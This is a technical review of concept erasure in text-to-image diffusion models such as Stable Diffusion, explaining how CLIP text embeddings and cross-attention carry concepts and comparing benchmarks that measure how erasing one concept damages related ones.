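# How concept suppression spreads through text embeddings and cross-attention in diffusion models

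## How a prompt controls the image, and where erasure methods intervene

Concept erasure alters a trained text-to-image model so that it no longer produces a chosen concept, such as a living artist's style, a celebrity's face, a cartoon character or nudity. Developers use it because the two older safeguards work poorly. They can filter the finished images, but anyone who has the model's code can switch the filter off. They can also clean the training data and train again, but this is expensive and the model may still produce the unwanted content. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023) puts the retraining for Stable Diffusion 2.0 at 150,000 hours of graphics-processor time; some erasure edits take less than a minute. On a set of 4,703 risky prompts, the retrained model still produced 417 images with exposed body parts, compared with 796 for version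 1.4.

Erasing a concept usually affects other concepts too. When Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025) erased "English springer", a breed of spaniel, in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, the model also became much worse at drawing related breeds, but it could still draw most unrelated objects nearly as well as before. Understanding how the damage spreads between breeds requires following a prompt through the model.

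### From words to vectors

Most erasure research uses Stable Diffusion, an open model that follows the latent diffusion design introduced in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021). The model has three parts. A text encoder converts the prompt into vectors. A denoiser turns random noise into an image step by step; in versions 1 and 2 it is a U-Net, a network that shrinks its input and then expands it again. An autoencoder converts between full-size images and latents, the much smaller arrays of numbers that the denoiser works on to save computation.

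The text encoder comes from CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI trained to match images with their captions. According to *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), the paper that introduced CLIP, the encoder splits lower-cased text into tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of about 49,000, adds a start token before them and an end-of-text token after them, and accepts at most 76 tokens. A transformer then computes one vector for each token, using only that token and the ones before it. In "a red car", the vector for "car" can therefore include information about "red", but not the reverse. *ReFACT* (2023) points out that only the end-of-text token can gather information from all the others. It is also the only token whose vector is compared with the image during CLIP's training.

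Stable Diffusion uses the whole sequence of vectors, from the start token through every word to the end token, rather than only a single summary vector (*The CLIP Model is Secretly an Image-to-Prompt Converter*, 2023). The text embedding of a prompt is therefore a list $c_1, \dots, c_L$, with one vector per token, and a concept whose name has several tokens occupies several places in it. Padding tokens extend short prompts to a fixed length. *Padding Tone* (2025) reports that Stable Diffusion 2 and SDXL, its larger successor with a second text encoder (Podell et al., 2023), make practically no use of these tokens.

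Generation starts from a latent of pure noise. At each step $t$ the denoiser receives the current latent $z_t$ and the text embedding $c$ and predicts the noise, and the sampler removes part of it. Fifty steps is a common setting. The model makes each prediction twice, once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, written $\varnothing$, and exaggerates the difference between the two:

$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon(z_t,\varnothing) + \alpha\,[\epsilon(z_t,c)-\epsilon(z_t,\varnothing)], \qquad \alpha>1.$$

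This technique, called classifier-free guidance, makes images follow their prompts more closely. It also means that a trained model already has a well-defined output for an empty prompt, and many erasure methods substitute that output for the one the concept would produce.

### Cross-attention

The text enters the denoiser through cross-attention layers at several depths of the U-Net. Take one such layer, and let $h_p$ be the features at position $p$ of the half-formed image. The layer computes a query from the image, and a key and a value from each token of the text:

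$$q_p = W_q h_p, \qquad k_i = W_k c_i, \qquad v_i = W_v c_i.$$

It then compares the query with every key, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and outputs the weighted average of the values:

$$a_{p,i} = \frac{\exp(q_p\cdot k_i/\sqrt d)}{\sum_j \exp(q_p\cdot k_j/\sqrt d)}, \qquad o_p=\sum_i a_{p,i}\,v_i ,$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. In matrix form this is the usual $\mathrm{softmax}(QK^\top/\sqrt d)\,V$. With the prompt "a cat on a sofa", the positions where a cat is taking shape have queries that fit the key of "cat", and so they receive mostly the value of "cat". Keys thus govern how much each position draws on a token, and values govern what it gets.

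Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues generated two similar pictures of cars, one from a prompt with the word "car" and one from a prompt without it. Cross-attention contributed to the car only in the first picture, while self-attention, in which image positions exchange information with each other, contributed to it in both. An edit to cross-attention therefore acts on what the prompt's words contribute, and a model may still draw a car if the rest of the scene suggests one.

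The text vectors stay the same throughout denoising, so each layer's keys and values are the same at every step and only the queries change. (Newer transformers such as Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX use joint attention, which updates the text vectors along with the image.)

Each cross-attention layer has its own $W_k$ and $W_v$, but within a layer the same two matrices serve every prompt and every concept, so no weights belong to "cat" alone. If an edit changes $W_v$ to $W_v+\Delta$, the value of every token shifts by $\Delta c_i$, and a word whose vector is close to the target's will usually get a similar shift. *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues, 2023) notes that when TIME, an earlier editing method, is used to make the model draw doctors as women, the edit may do the same to teachers. TIME penalizes large changes to the matrix, but the penalty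 applies equally in all directions and doesn't specifically protect teachers.

### The erasure objective

Most erasure methods, whatever part of the model they alter, solve some version of one problem. In the notation of Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SELECT*, slightly adapted, it is

$$\Delta^\star=\arg\min_{\Delta}\; D\big(f_{W+\Delta}(c_{\text{target}}),\,f_{W}(c_{\text{repl}})\big)+\lambda\, D\big(f_{W+\Delta}(C_{\text{ret}}),\,f_{W}(C_{\text{ret}})\big).$$

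Here $W$ is the original weights, $\Delta$ is the change to them, $f$ is some behaviour of the model, and $D$ is a measure of difference. The erasure term makes the edited model respond to the target concept as the original model responds to a replacement concept. The retention term penalizes changes in the responses to a set of retained concepts, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of that penalty.

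Methods define $f$ differently. In methods that train by gradient descent, $f$ is usually the denoiser's noise prediction, so the comparison involves the whole image-generation process. In closed-form edits such as Unified Concept Editing (UCE), $f$ is only the product $Wc$ inside a cross-attention layer, which makes the objective a least-squares problem with an exact solution. *Empty SPACE* (2026) writes the same objective with an extra term that keeps the new matrix close to the old one, partly to protect concepts in general and partly to guarantee that the solution exists.

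The replacement is the developer's choice. The artist's name "Kelly McKernan" becomes "art" in UCE, and "nudity" becomes the empty prompt; *SPEED* (2025) sends "Snoopy" to "dog". Papers call the replacement an anchor, a destination, a guide or a surrogate, and Bui and colleagues, confusingly, call it the "target". A few methods depart from the pattern. Forget-Me-Not has no replacement at all, as *EMMA* (2025), a benchmark of erasure methods, explains: it drives the attention scores of the target's tokens towards zero. Erased Stable Diffusion, or ESD, the method of Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, trains the model towards

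$$\epsilon_{\text{new}}(z_t,c) = \epsilon(z_t,\varnothing)-\eta\,[\epsilon(z_t,c)-\epsilon(z_t,\varnothing)],$$

where $\eta$ sets the strength. Summaries often describe this as mapping the target to a blank prompt, but for any $\eta$ above zero it goes past the blank and pushes the image away from the concept.

The retention term covers only the concepts on the developer's list, and others to the extent that they resemble those. Training does not penalise damage to any other concept. In the simplest version that Bui and colleagues describe, the list contains only the neutral prompt.

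### Five places to intervene

Two surveys, *A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) and *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2025), sort erasure methods by the component they act on. The methods intervene at five main points between the prompt and the image.

The earliest place to intervene is the text encoder's weights. ReFACT changes them with a closed-form edit, and AdvUnlearn fine-tunes the encoder against prompts designed to bring the concept back. Every later layer then receives altered vectors. A developer can reuse the edited encoder in another image model that has the same text encoder. Kim and Qi consider this the main appeal of the approach.

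A developer can also leave the encoder unchanged and edit its output at run time. SAFREE, for example, looks for unwanted content in each prompt's text embedding and projects it out before generation begins. No weights change, so one copy of the model can serve many erasure lists. According to *Compositional Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Hierarchically Grounded Semantic Surgery* (2026), such an edit is only as reliable as the signals in the text used to select which words to alter.

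The key and value projections come next. TIME and UCE edit them in closed form, while ESD-x, a variant of ESD, fine-tunes the cross-attention layers by gradient descent. Some methods intervene at the same stage but leave the matrices unchanged. AdaVD subtracts the component along the target's direction from each value vector as it is computed. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (Upman et al., 2026) does the same, but adjusts the direction to avoid components that a set of retained concepts depend on.

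A fourth option is to change the denoiser's remaining weights. ESD-u, the counterpart of ESD-x, trains everything except cross-attention, and ConceptPrune removes neurons that respond strongly to the target. These weights contribute to a concept whether or not the prompt names it, so changing them can affect images whose prompts don't mention it. When Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style with ESD-u, other artists' styles also lost some of their features, whereas with ESD-x the change appeared mainly when the prompt contained his name.

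Finally, some methods use adapters, which are small trainable modules attached to a frozen network. SPM adds very small ones to the denoiser. According to *Erasing More Than Intended?* (2025), Receler puts a light "eraser" layer after each cross-attention layer to remove the concept from that layer's output. *MACE* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trains a LoRA adapter for each concept. Each adapter is a pair of thin matrices whose product is added to a larger matrix. *MACE* then merges all the adapters into the key and value projections, so the erasures are again stored in shared weights.

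Xie and colleagues rate each combination of place and technique for effectiveness and for how well the model keeps its general abilities. These ratings are rough judgements, and they are inconsistent between the two summary tables. Loss-based training of the text encoder gets "moderate" for general ability in one table and "high" in the other. Comparing the places reliably requires experiments that run several methods on the same prompts.

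### Wanted and unwanted spread

Spillover is any loss or change in the generation of concepts other than the target that results from erasing the target. Locality is the degree to which an edit changes the target and nothing else. (Bui and colleagues use "locality" in another sense, for their finding that the damage clusters around the erased concept.)

Spread counts as spillover only when it is unwanted. A developer who erases "car" also wants to suppress "automobile" and "red car". Lu and colleagues judge an erasure by three criteria: efficacy (the named phrase no longer produces the concept), generality (its synonyms don't either), and specificity (unrelated concepts survive). Their specificity test includes people who share a first name, so erasing Bill Clinton should not affect Bill Murray.

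*Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) uses a tree of concepts to define what should be erased and what should be preserved. The erase set is the target and everything below it in the tree, and the preserve set is everything else. If the target is "vehicle", then "car", "bus" and "small red car" should be erased. If it is "car", then "red car" should be erased, while "bus" and "truck" should be preserved. If it is "red car", then "red bus" should be preserved.

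The tree shows why the task is hard. A method should erase the target's synonyms but keep its siblings, yet both may lie close to the target in the text embedding, so the method cannot rely on distance alone to separate them. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) notes a related gap in methods that confine the edit to the part of the image where the target appears. Even with that restriction, the edit can still damage a bird of a neighbouring species in the same spot.

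How far an erasure should reach is sometimes a policy choice. SAFER, one of the methods Xie and colleagues cover, erases Van Gogh's style more thoroughly by grouping "Van Gogh" with "Starry Night" and "Sunflower". This grouping makes sense for blocking imitations, but less sense if users still want photographs of sunflowers. With nudity, developers usually want the erasure to affect even prompts that never mention it. ESD-u worked best for nudity in tests by Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, although its wide reach is a fault when the target is an artist.

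### Measuring the effects

The most direct measure is classification accuracy. Researchers generate images of a concept and count how often a classifier recognises it; after an erasure the figure should be low for the target and its synonyms and high for everything else. Lu and colleagues erased each of ten everyday classes, such as airplane and cat, from Stable Diffusion 1.4 in turn. Averaged over the ten, the classifier still recognised the erased class in 14% of images after UCE and in 18% after ESD-u. For synonyms the figures were 23% and 16%, and for the nine other classes 98% and 87%. So ESD-u caught more synonyms and damaged more bystanders. Bui and colleagues turn the same idea into a measure of spillover for one pair of concepts, the detection rate of concept $j$ before the erasure of concept $e$ minus the rate after it:

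$$\Delta(e,j)=G_0(j)-G_e(j).$$

Three other scores usually come from everyday captions in the COCO image collection:

- CLIP score is the similarity that CLIP computes between an image and its prompt, and higher is better.
- FID, or Fréchet Inception Distance, compares the statistics of a large set of generated images with those of a reference set, and lower is better.
- LPIPS measures the perceptual difference between two images, here the ones that the original and the edited model make from the same prompt and the same starting noise. Zero means no difference.

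Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues recorded all three while they erased more and more artists with UCE:

| Artists erased | CLIP score | FID | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.32 | 14.49 | – |
| 1 | 31.35 | 14.37 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 31.22 | 15.10 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 30.08 | 15.09 | 0.30 |
| 500 | 21.06 | 72.40 | 0.44 |
| 1,000 | 16.79 | 85.48 | 0.47 |

With 50 artists erased, the CLIP score and FID are close to those of the original model, though LPIPS shows that the images have changed. With 500 erased, the model has largely broken down. General captions are a poor way to detect spillover, because a model can lose the ability to draw several breeds of spaniel without much effect on its average score over thousands of street scenes and kitchens.

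Accuracy depends just as much on which "other" concepts are tested. UCE kept 98% accuracy on Lu and colleagues' nine remaining classes with plain prompts. Saha and colleagues' preserve set draws on 5,056 prompts, such as "a small red wooden car", and includes concepts closely related to the target. On that set, UCE's accuracy was 67%, compared with 92% for the unedited model.

A high erasure rate alone proves little, since a model that produces only noise would score perfectly. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) reports that the method SAeUron erased its targets in 100% of cases, but the average CLIP score fell from 25.75 to 14.07. The paper's own method, CeFlune, reached 96.83% with a CLIP score of 24.57. CLIP scores from different papers are hard to compare because the prompts differ. Erasure rates are also hard to compare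 because papers define them differently. This paper counts the images from which the concept is gone, whereas Kim and Qi's "erasure success rate" counts those in which it remains, so lower is better on their measure.

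## Which other concepts are affected, and how strongly

An average accuracy score measures how much damage an erasure does, but not which concepts it damages. Three benchmarks from 2025 break the damage down by concept: NetFive, by Bui and colleagues; EraseBench, from *Erasing More Than Intended?*; and Side Effect Evaluation, or SEE, by Saha and colleagues. In all three, the concepts closest to the target are damaged most. The results for distant concepts seem to conflict. In NetFive, most unrelated concepts hardly change, but in SEE, the edited models fail on about a third or more of the prompts that the erasure should not affect, and most of those prompts have little to do with the target.

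### A matrix of losses

NetFive consists of 25 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, in five groups: dogs, vehicles, musical instruments, buildings and equipment. Bui and colleagues started each group with one class, such as English springer or church, and generated 500 images of it with Stable Diffusion. They ran an image classifier (ResNet-50) on the images and chose four more classes from those that appeared most often in its top ten predictions. "Related" here means similar according to the classifier, and the classes in some groups are much more similar than in others. Monastery was in the top ten predictions for 445 of the 500 church images, but projector was in the top ten for only 9 of the 500 cassette player images.

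They then erased one concept at a time, with the empty prompt as the replacement, and generated 500 new images of every concept. An image counted as correct if the right class was among the classifier's top five predictions. The losses $\Delta(e,j)$ form a matrix with a row for each erased concept $e$ and a column for each tested concept $j$.

In the row for "English springer", only the springer itself, which the classifier no longer found in any image, and the other four breeds (Clumber spaniel, English setter, Blenheim spaniel and border collie) have large losses. The other rows look similar, with large losses mostly inside the erased concept's own group. Bui and colleagues also erased "Taylor Swift", "Van Gogh", "gun" and "nudity", which belong to none of the groups, and this did little harm to the 25 concepts.

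"Bell cote" (a small shelter for church bells) and "oboe" broke the pattern, losing accuracy whatever was erased, even Taylor Swift. The original model already had trouble with both: the classifier recognised them in roughly 60 to 80% of images, compared with nearly 100% for most other concepts. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the two fragile concepts were "bell cote" and "projector", so fragility depends on how well a particular model has learned a concept. This is probably because many images of a poorly learned concept are already borderline, and even a small change in the weights spoils them.

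The matrix is also asymmetric, so erasing concept A can damage B much more than erasing B damages A. Ordinary measures of distance, such as the cosine similarity of two text embeddings, can't explain this difference by themselves because they are the same in both directions. Differences in fragility would produce some asymmetry, because erasing "oboe" should damage a well-learned concept like "French horn" less than erasing "French horn" damages "oboe".

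The top-five rule makes the boundary between damaged and undamaged concepts look sharper than it is. Bui and colleagues had a good reason to use it, because ImageNet's classes overlap. For the original model's images of cassette players, the right label was the classifier's top guess only 5% of the time, but it was in the top five 97% of the time. However, the rule can hide partial damage, because a Clumber spaniel that has lost some distinguishing features may still count as correct. When the researchers looked only at the top guess, the losses for "oboe" exceeded 30 points in every row. The classifier's confidence scores also showed weak effects on concepts outside the erased group.

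Locality also weakens when a developer erases several concepts together. Bui and colleagues used ESD to erase all 25 NetFive concepts from a single model, then checked 75 other ImageNet classes. Average accuracy fell from 98% to 61% for the 25 classes they had picked as similar, and from 96% to 78% for the 50 unrelated ones. Among the similar classes, accuracy stayed at 94% for those related to the dogs, such as Chihuahua and red fox, but fell to 22% for those related to the equipment, such as laptop and television.

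The loss depends on more than the number of erased concepts. In another of their tests, erasing just five easily recognised classes with ESD cut accuracy on five others from 98% to 56%. With UCE, accuracy fell to about 50% in that test and to 0.1% when all 25 concepts were erased. Yet Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues had erased 50 artists with UCE with little loss of general image quality, so the settings or the kind of concept probably contributed to the collapse.

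### What the target becomes

Bui and colleagues next tested whether a different replacement would reduce the damage. In each group, they erased one concept seven times, mapping it to a different target each time: a synonym, two closely related concepts, a broader category, two unrelated concepts and the empty prompt.

Replacing the target with a synonym did the least damage to other concepts, but mainly because it barely erased the target. A model that maps "garbage truck" to "waste collection vehicle" still draws garbage trucks. Unrelated replacements did about as much damage as the empty prompt. Among the replacements that removed the target, closely related concepts did the least damage in all five groups. For example, mapping "English springer" to "Clumber spaniel", or "garbage truck" to "moving van", damaged the rest of the group less than mapping the target to the empty prompt.

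Mapping a concept to a broader category worked less well than Bui and colleagues' reasoning suggests. They argue that mapping "English springer" to "dog" should harm other concepts less than mapping it to an empty prompt, because it should require a smaller change to the model. In the test, however, mapping to "dog" still impaired the model's generation of other breeds. In some groups, the broader category also erased the target concept less completely.

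This matters in practice because methods such as UCE and SPEED use broader categories as replacements. In a small test, *Erasing More Than Intended?* also found that mapping Van Gogh to "Post-Impressionism" and the internet celebrity Grumpy Cat to "Internet meme" did not consistently prevent damage to similar concepts. The evidence for using closely related concepts as replacements is stronger, but it comes from only five erased concepts. It led Bui and colleagues to develop Adaptive Guided Erasure, which searches for a suitable replacement during training.

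### Different kinds of closeness

Two concepts can be close because they look alike or belong to the same category, or because people usually mention them together. EraseBench tests these relations separately. A language model proposed related concepts for each target concept, and the researchers discarded any that image models consistently failed to draw. Gemini Flash, a Google language model, wrote more than ten prompts per concept, from "an image of a lynx" to full descriptions of a lynx in a jungle. The researchers generated ten images from each prompt and used CLIP to classify them.

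The table gives CLIP's accuracy, in percent, on the related concepts that each erasure should have preserved. The last column covers pairs such as lock and key.

| Method | Similar-looking objects | Artists with similar styles | Paired objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 85.0 | 69.0 | 88.5 |
| UCE | 82.7 | 61.0 | 86.1 |
| MACE | 66.4 | 49.2 | 70.7 |
| ESD | 65.9 | 40.3 | 70.6 |
| AdvUnlearn | 64.3 | 27.4 | 64.6 |
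| Receler | 65.4 | 22.8 | 57.5 |

A fourth test, called "subset-superset", mostly compares members of one category, such as goldfish and guppy or crocodile and alligator. The unedited model scored 92% on it, MACE 67%, AdvUnlearn 60% and Receler 37%.

On average, UCE affected other concepts far less than the other methods did, but it also erased less. In the test with similar-looking objects, CLIP still recognised the target in 42% of UCE's images, compared with 8% for Receler and 9% for AdvUnlearn. UCE also caused some severe losses despite its good average. For example, when it erased "goat", accuracy for "sheep" fell from 99% to 37%.

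Results for single concepts support both of NetFive's main findings. When *Erasing More Than Intended?* tested the erasure of "cat", accuracy for "hot air balloon" and "house" stayed at 100% with all five methods, including Receler, which cut "tiger" from 100% to 27%. Concepts that the original model drew less reliably often lost more accuracy. With ESD, erasing "cat" cut "panther" from 84% to 42% but "tiger" only from 100% to 94%, and erasing "goldfish" cut "guppy" from 65% to 32% but "clownfish" only from 100% to 97%. Concepts that the original model drew reliably can still lose accuracy, as the sheep results show.

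The paired objects suggest that spillover doesn't depend on appearance alone. A key looks nothing like a lock, yet erasing "lock" reduced accuracy for "key" from 98% to 59% with ESD and to 30% with Receler. Erasing "cup" reduced accuracy for "saucer" less, from 87% to between 68% and 80% depending on the method.

Classification accuracy also misses damage that leaves the subject recognisable. To measure this damage, the study used a model trained on human ratings, which gives higher scores to images with fewer distortions. Erasing "cat" lowered the average score from 88 to 72 with UCE, 74 with MACE and 75 with AdvUnlearn, so UCE's advantage disappeared. Typical faults included misplaced body parts and blurring. Eleven people compared 50 pairs of images of non-erased concepts and generally preferred the original model's pictures to UCE's for quality and freedom from distortion. They saw less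 difference in how well the pictures matched the prompt.

The researchers also tried to protect the neighbours by adding them to the retained concepts. While erasing "cat", they added "tiger", "panther" and similar animals one by one. Images of these animals improved but remained worse than before the erasure, and as the list grew, cats began to reappear. Retaining unrelated concepts such as "house" and "boat" did not prevent the distortions.

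### Adding colours, sizes and materials

SEE is larger than the other two benchmarks and uses a different kind of prompt. Saha and colleagues took 79 everyday objects from the COCO collection and combined each with three optional attributes: size (small, medium or large), colour (red, green or blue) and material (wooden, rubber or metallic). Counting omission as a fourth option for each attribute, this gives $4\times4\times4=64$ prompts per object and 5,056 in all. Each edited model generated four images per prompt, or 20,224 images.

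The study covers six methods. One of them, RECE, is a closed-form method like UCE, but it also searches for embeddings that would bring the target back and removes those too. The study evaluated the results with CLIP and three visual question-answering models. The table gives the CLIP results for Stable Diffusion 1.4, in percent.

| Method | Target still present | Preserved concepts present | Attribute moved to the other object |
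|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 92.7 | 92.2 | 35.0 |
| UCE | 30.0 | 66.9 | 52.1 |
| RECE | 23.1 | 57.6 | 57.3 |
| MACE | 28.7 | 55.5 | 58.9 |
| AdvUnlearn | 24.7 | 54.9 | 60.0 |
| ESD | 32.8 | 53.9 | 60.9 |
| SPM | 34.4 | 53.3 | 61.1 |

The other judges gave similar figures. The researchers also ran four of the methods on versions 1.5 and 2.1, with similar results. Erasing a concept often did not fully erase its subtypes. For example, a model with "vehicle" erased would still usually draw a car when asked.

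Among the concepts meant to be preserved, accuracy was lowest for those closest to the target. Saha and colleagues found this trend whether they measured closeness by the similarity of CLIP text embeddings or by the number of attributes that must be added, removed or changed to turn one phrase into the other. Erasing "cup" reduced accuracy for "wine glass" from about 91% to between 41% and 48%. Erasing "blue couch" left the model unable to draw a blue chair, whichever method was used. But some failures have no obvious connection to the target. After "large bed" was erased, the models did poorly on "red clock", though the two phrases share neither a word nor a category.

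The table's last column measures attribute leakage, in which a word that describes one object changes another. The prompts named the target with an attribute and a second object without one, such as "a wooden bench and a bird". The unedited model gave the attribute to the wrong object 35% of the time, and the edited models did so 52 to 61% of the time. Size leaked most, up to 76% of the time with RECE, but it already leaked 55% of the time in the unedited model. Colour leaked 20% of the time in the unedited model and 46 to 50% of the time in the edited models.

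The attention maps, which show how strongly each image position draws on a given word, suggest how this happens. In the bench example, attention for "wooden" was on the bench before the erasure and on the bird afterwards, and the model drew a wooden bird. When "large couch" appeared with a donut, "large" moved to the donut. "Wooden" stays in the prompt after "bench" is erased, so its value is still available to the denoiser, which may apply it to whatever object remains. Some of this leakage may therefore come from the missing object and not from damage to the model's representation of a bird. Running the unedited model on the same prompt without "bench" would help separate the two causes.

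Saha and colleagues also measured how widely attention for the target's own word spread across the image. In an ordinary model, attention is compact when the object appears and diffuse when it doesn't. After erasure, they found the reverse. Attention stayed compact where the target had disappeared and scattered into the background where it still appeared. RECE had the lowest target accuracy and little scatter, while attention scattered more with UCE and SPM. The object can evidently vanish without attention leaving its region, since an edit can change the values instead.

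### Why SEE finds wider damage

Erasure must have damaged many objects outside the target's category, because SEE's averages are too low to be explained by damage to close neighbours alone. When the target is an object such as "dog", the test has 78 other objects to preserve. At most nine of them share the target's category, since SEE's largest categories have ten members. If an erasure destroyed all nine and left everything else untouched, average accuracy would fall from 92% to about 81%. It fell to 67% with UCE and to between 53% and 60% with the other methods.

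The choice of objects doesn't explain SEE's lower scores either. *EMMA* covers the same 79 objects, but with plain prompts such as "an image of a bicycle" and a classifier trained on COCO. It compares fifteen random objects with the five most similar to each target. The unedited model scored about 94% on both sets. UCE scored 93% on the random objects and 86% on the similar ones, MACE 92% and 79%, and ESD 88% and 75%. Even the similar objects scored much higher than SEE's average preserved concept.

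The wording of the prompts is therefore the most likely explanation. In SEE, 63 of every 64 prompts contain at least one attribute, and many describe things that rarely exist, such as a small green rubber giraffe. A model may draw these less reliably than an ordinary giraffe, much as it draws an oboe less reliably than a French horn. The prompts also share words. "Large" occurs in a quarter of them, so an edit aimed at "large bed" could affect many of them. This would not explain the failure on "red clock", though.

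Differences in scoring may add to the gap. SEE's four classifiers check for the whole phrase, so a bus of the wrong colour can count as a failure, whereas NetFive and *EMMA* check only for the object, and NetFive's top-five rule is more lenient still. A single faulty classifier does not explain the gap, because SEE's four differ by only about three points for any one method.

Objects that the unedited model already handled poorly account for very little of the drop in the overall average. Saha and colleagues report that this model scored only 37 to 38% on prompts about forks, beds and toasters, compared with an average of 92%. Even if an erasure had reduced all three scores to zero, the overall average would have fallen by less than two points.

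*EMMA* changes both the prompts and the classifier, so it cannot show how much each contributes to its results. Separate SEE scores for the 79 bare nouns and for the longer phrases would mostly answer this. For now, the results are consistent with each other if erasing one object strongly affects its neighbours, slightly affects other plainly named objects, and has a wider effect on unusual combinations of words.

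A newer study, *You Can't Have It Both Ways* (Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, 2026), supports the first two parts of this reading. It used thirteen methods to erase dog, bear, horse, cat and castle, and tested both neighbouring concepts and unrelated controls. The table shows six of the methods. The last two columns give the share of the original model's accuracy that remained after erasure.

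| Method | Target removed (%) | Neighbours kept (%) | Unrelated concepts kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 80.6 | 88.6 | 99.3 |
| ESD | 80.7 | 80.6 | 97.0 |
| TRUST | 94.2 | 76.4 | 98.0 |
| AdvUnlearn | 98.5 | 71.5 | 99.4 |
| RECE | 99.4 | 56.1 | 93.5 |
| STEREO | 99.8 | 18.0 | 70.8 |

TRUST fine-tunes only neurons associated with the target, while STEREO trains against prompts designed to recover it. Most methods mainly damage neighbouring concepts, but STEREO is the exception, with heavy losses even among unrelated ones. Averaged over the five targets, none of the thirteen methods removed the target from more than 90% of images while keeping more than 80% of the neighbours' accuracy. In a smaller test on FLUX, a newer architecture, the damage from ESD was also local, with only 36 to 41% of accuracy kept for neighbours but 95 to 99% for unrelated concepts.

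Locality holds less well for artistic styles. In *EMMA*, the unedited model produced a recognisable style in about 68% of images. After ESD erased one style, accuracy fell to 31% on randomly chosen other styles and 20% on similar ones. The corresponding figures were 40% and 30% for UCE, and 62% and 58% for MACE. All styles may be near neighbours of one another, and the model's low starting accuracy suggests that many are easily disrupted. Spillover can also make a concept easier to recognise, as when UCE raised accuracy on randomly chosen other celebrities from 79% to 87%.

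### Can overlap predict the damage?

Wang and colleagues propose that neighbours suffer because they share internal activations with the target. They record the output of a cross-attention layer for many prompts and treat the activations that produce a concept as a region, $R$. The overlap for a target $e$ is the share of its region that other concepts also occupy:

$$\kappa(e)=\frac{\mathrm{vol}\big(R_e\cap\bigcup_{j\neq e}R_j\big)}{\mathrm{vol}(R_e)}.$$

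The overlap between the two concepts is estimated by counting how many of the target's activations lie within a fixed distance of a neighbour's. The result was 0.89 for "dog" and 0.27 for "castle". Unlike cosine similarity, this measure can be asymmetric, because a small region may lie almost entirely inside a large one.

Across the first five targets, STEREO consistently did more damage where the overlap was higher. The neighbours of "castle" kept 32% of their accuracy, those of "cat" 28%, and those of "dog" only 2%. The trend was much weaker when the researchers added five more targets, from "snake" (0.37) to "car" (0.83), and tested four methods. The average for neighbours then fell only from 65% to 59%. The overlap estimate also depends on when it is measured during generation. For "castle" it was 0.27 at the halfway point but 0.77 at step 10 of 50. The ranking of concepts changed much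 less than the values, so the measure is better for comparing targets than for predicting how much damage a particular erasure will do.

Wang and colleagues also derive a lower limit on the damage. If an edited model produces the target with probability at most $\varepsilon$ for any prompt, the average change in activations for other concepts, $\gamma$, must satisfy

$$\gamma\;\ge\;\kappa\,\frac{1-\varepsilon}{L},$$

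where $L$ limits how quickly the chance of drawing a concept can change as the activations change. More overlap or more thorough erasure then means more disturbance elsewhere. The proof assumes that a successful erasure must shift every activation in the target's region, including those that come from prompts about neighbours. If a method could move the activations for "horse" without moving nearby ones for "donkey", the limit would not apply to it. Measurements on six methods that erased "horse" support the assumption for those methods. With TRUST, for instance, activations moved by an average of 15.8 units for the target, 8.8 for neighbours and 3.1 for unrelated concepts.

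## How the text encoder ties concepts and words together

Most erasure methods do the greatest damage to the concepts closest to the target. This is partly because the text encoder connects concepts in two ways before denoising begins. It gives similar vectors to prompts about related concepts, so an edit aimed at one concept can affect another. It also mixes information between the words in a prompt, so the vector for "dawn" in "an airplane at dawn" contains some information about the airplane. A concept can therefore remain after its name is erased, and removing the remaining traces requires editing words that many other prompts use.

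### Why related concepts get similar vectors

Researchers usually measure the closeness of two vectors $x$ and $y$ by their cosine similarity:

$$\cos(x,y)=\frac{x\cdot y}{\lVert x\rVert\,\lVert y\rVert}.$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Its numerator, the inner product, also depends on the vectors' lengths and helps determine how much a weight edit made for one vector changes the output for another.

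CLIP's text encoder turns a prompt into a list of vectors, one per token, so one can compare two prompts by their end-of-text vectors alone or position by position. Each vector depends only on its own token and the tokens before it, so two prompts that begin with the same words have identical vectors up to the first word that differs. For example, "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" have a similarity of exactly 1 at the start token and at each word of "a photo of a", and can differ only from the noun onward.

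Shared first names are a hard case. The vector for "Bill" is the same in "a portrait of Bill Clinton" and "a portrait of Bill Murray", so any change to a key or value matrix affects its output equally for both men. Suppose a least-squares edit assigns this vector a new output $a$ for Clinton and its old output $b$ for Murray, with weight $\lambda$ on the old output. The best compromise is $(a+\lambda b)/(1+\lambda)$, which is halfway between the two when $\lambda=1$. A shared surname causes less trouble because the vector for "Clinton" contains information from the first name, so it is similar but not identical in "Bill Clinton" and "Hillary Clinton".

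Concepts also resemble each other because they appear in similar contexts. Wang and colleagues give the example of "a horse in a field" and "a donkey in a field", and note that text encoders often treat a prompt as a bag of words, with little regard to word order. Context alone can lead the model to draw a concept. The researchers wrote prompts that left out the target concept's name but kept words that often accompany it, such as "jockey" and "racetrack" for a horse. The original Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew the unnamed target in 59% of these images, averaged over five targets. UCE reduced the figure to 10.5% and STEREO to 3.5%.

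*RealEra* (2024), an erasure method that searches for such associations, lists "airport" and "An-225 Mriya" (a giant cargo plane) for "airplane", and "Mission Impossible" for "Tom Cruise". The cargo plane is a kind of airplane and should be erased with it, but a user may reasonably want a picture of an empty airport. The association doesn't show whether a related concept should be erased too.

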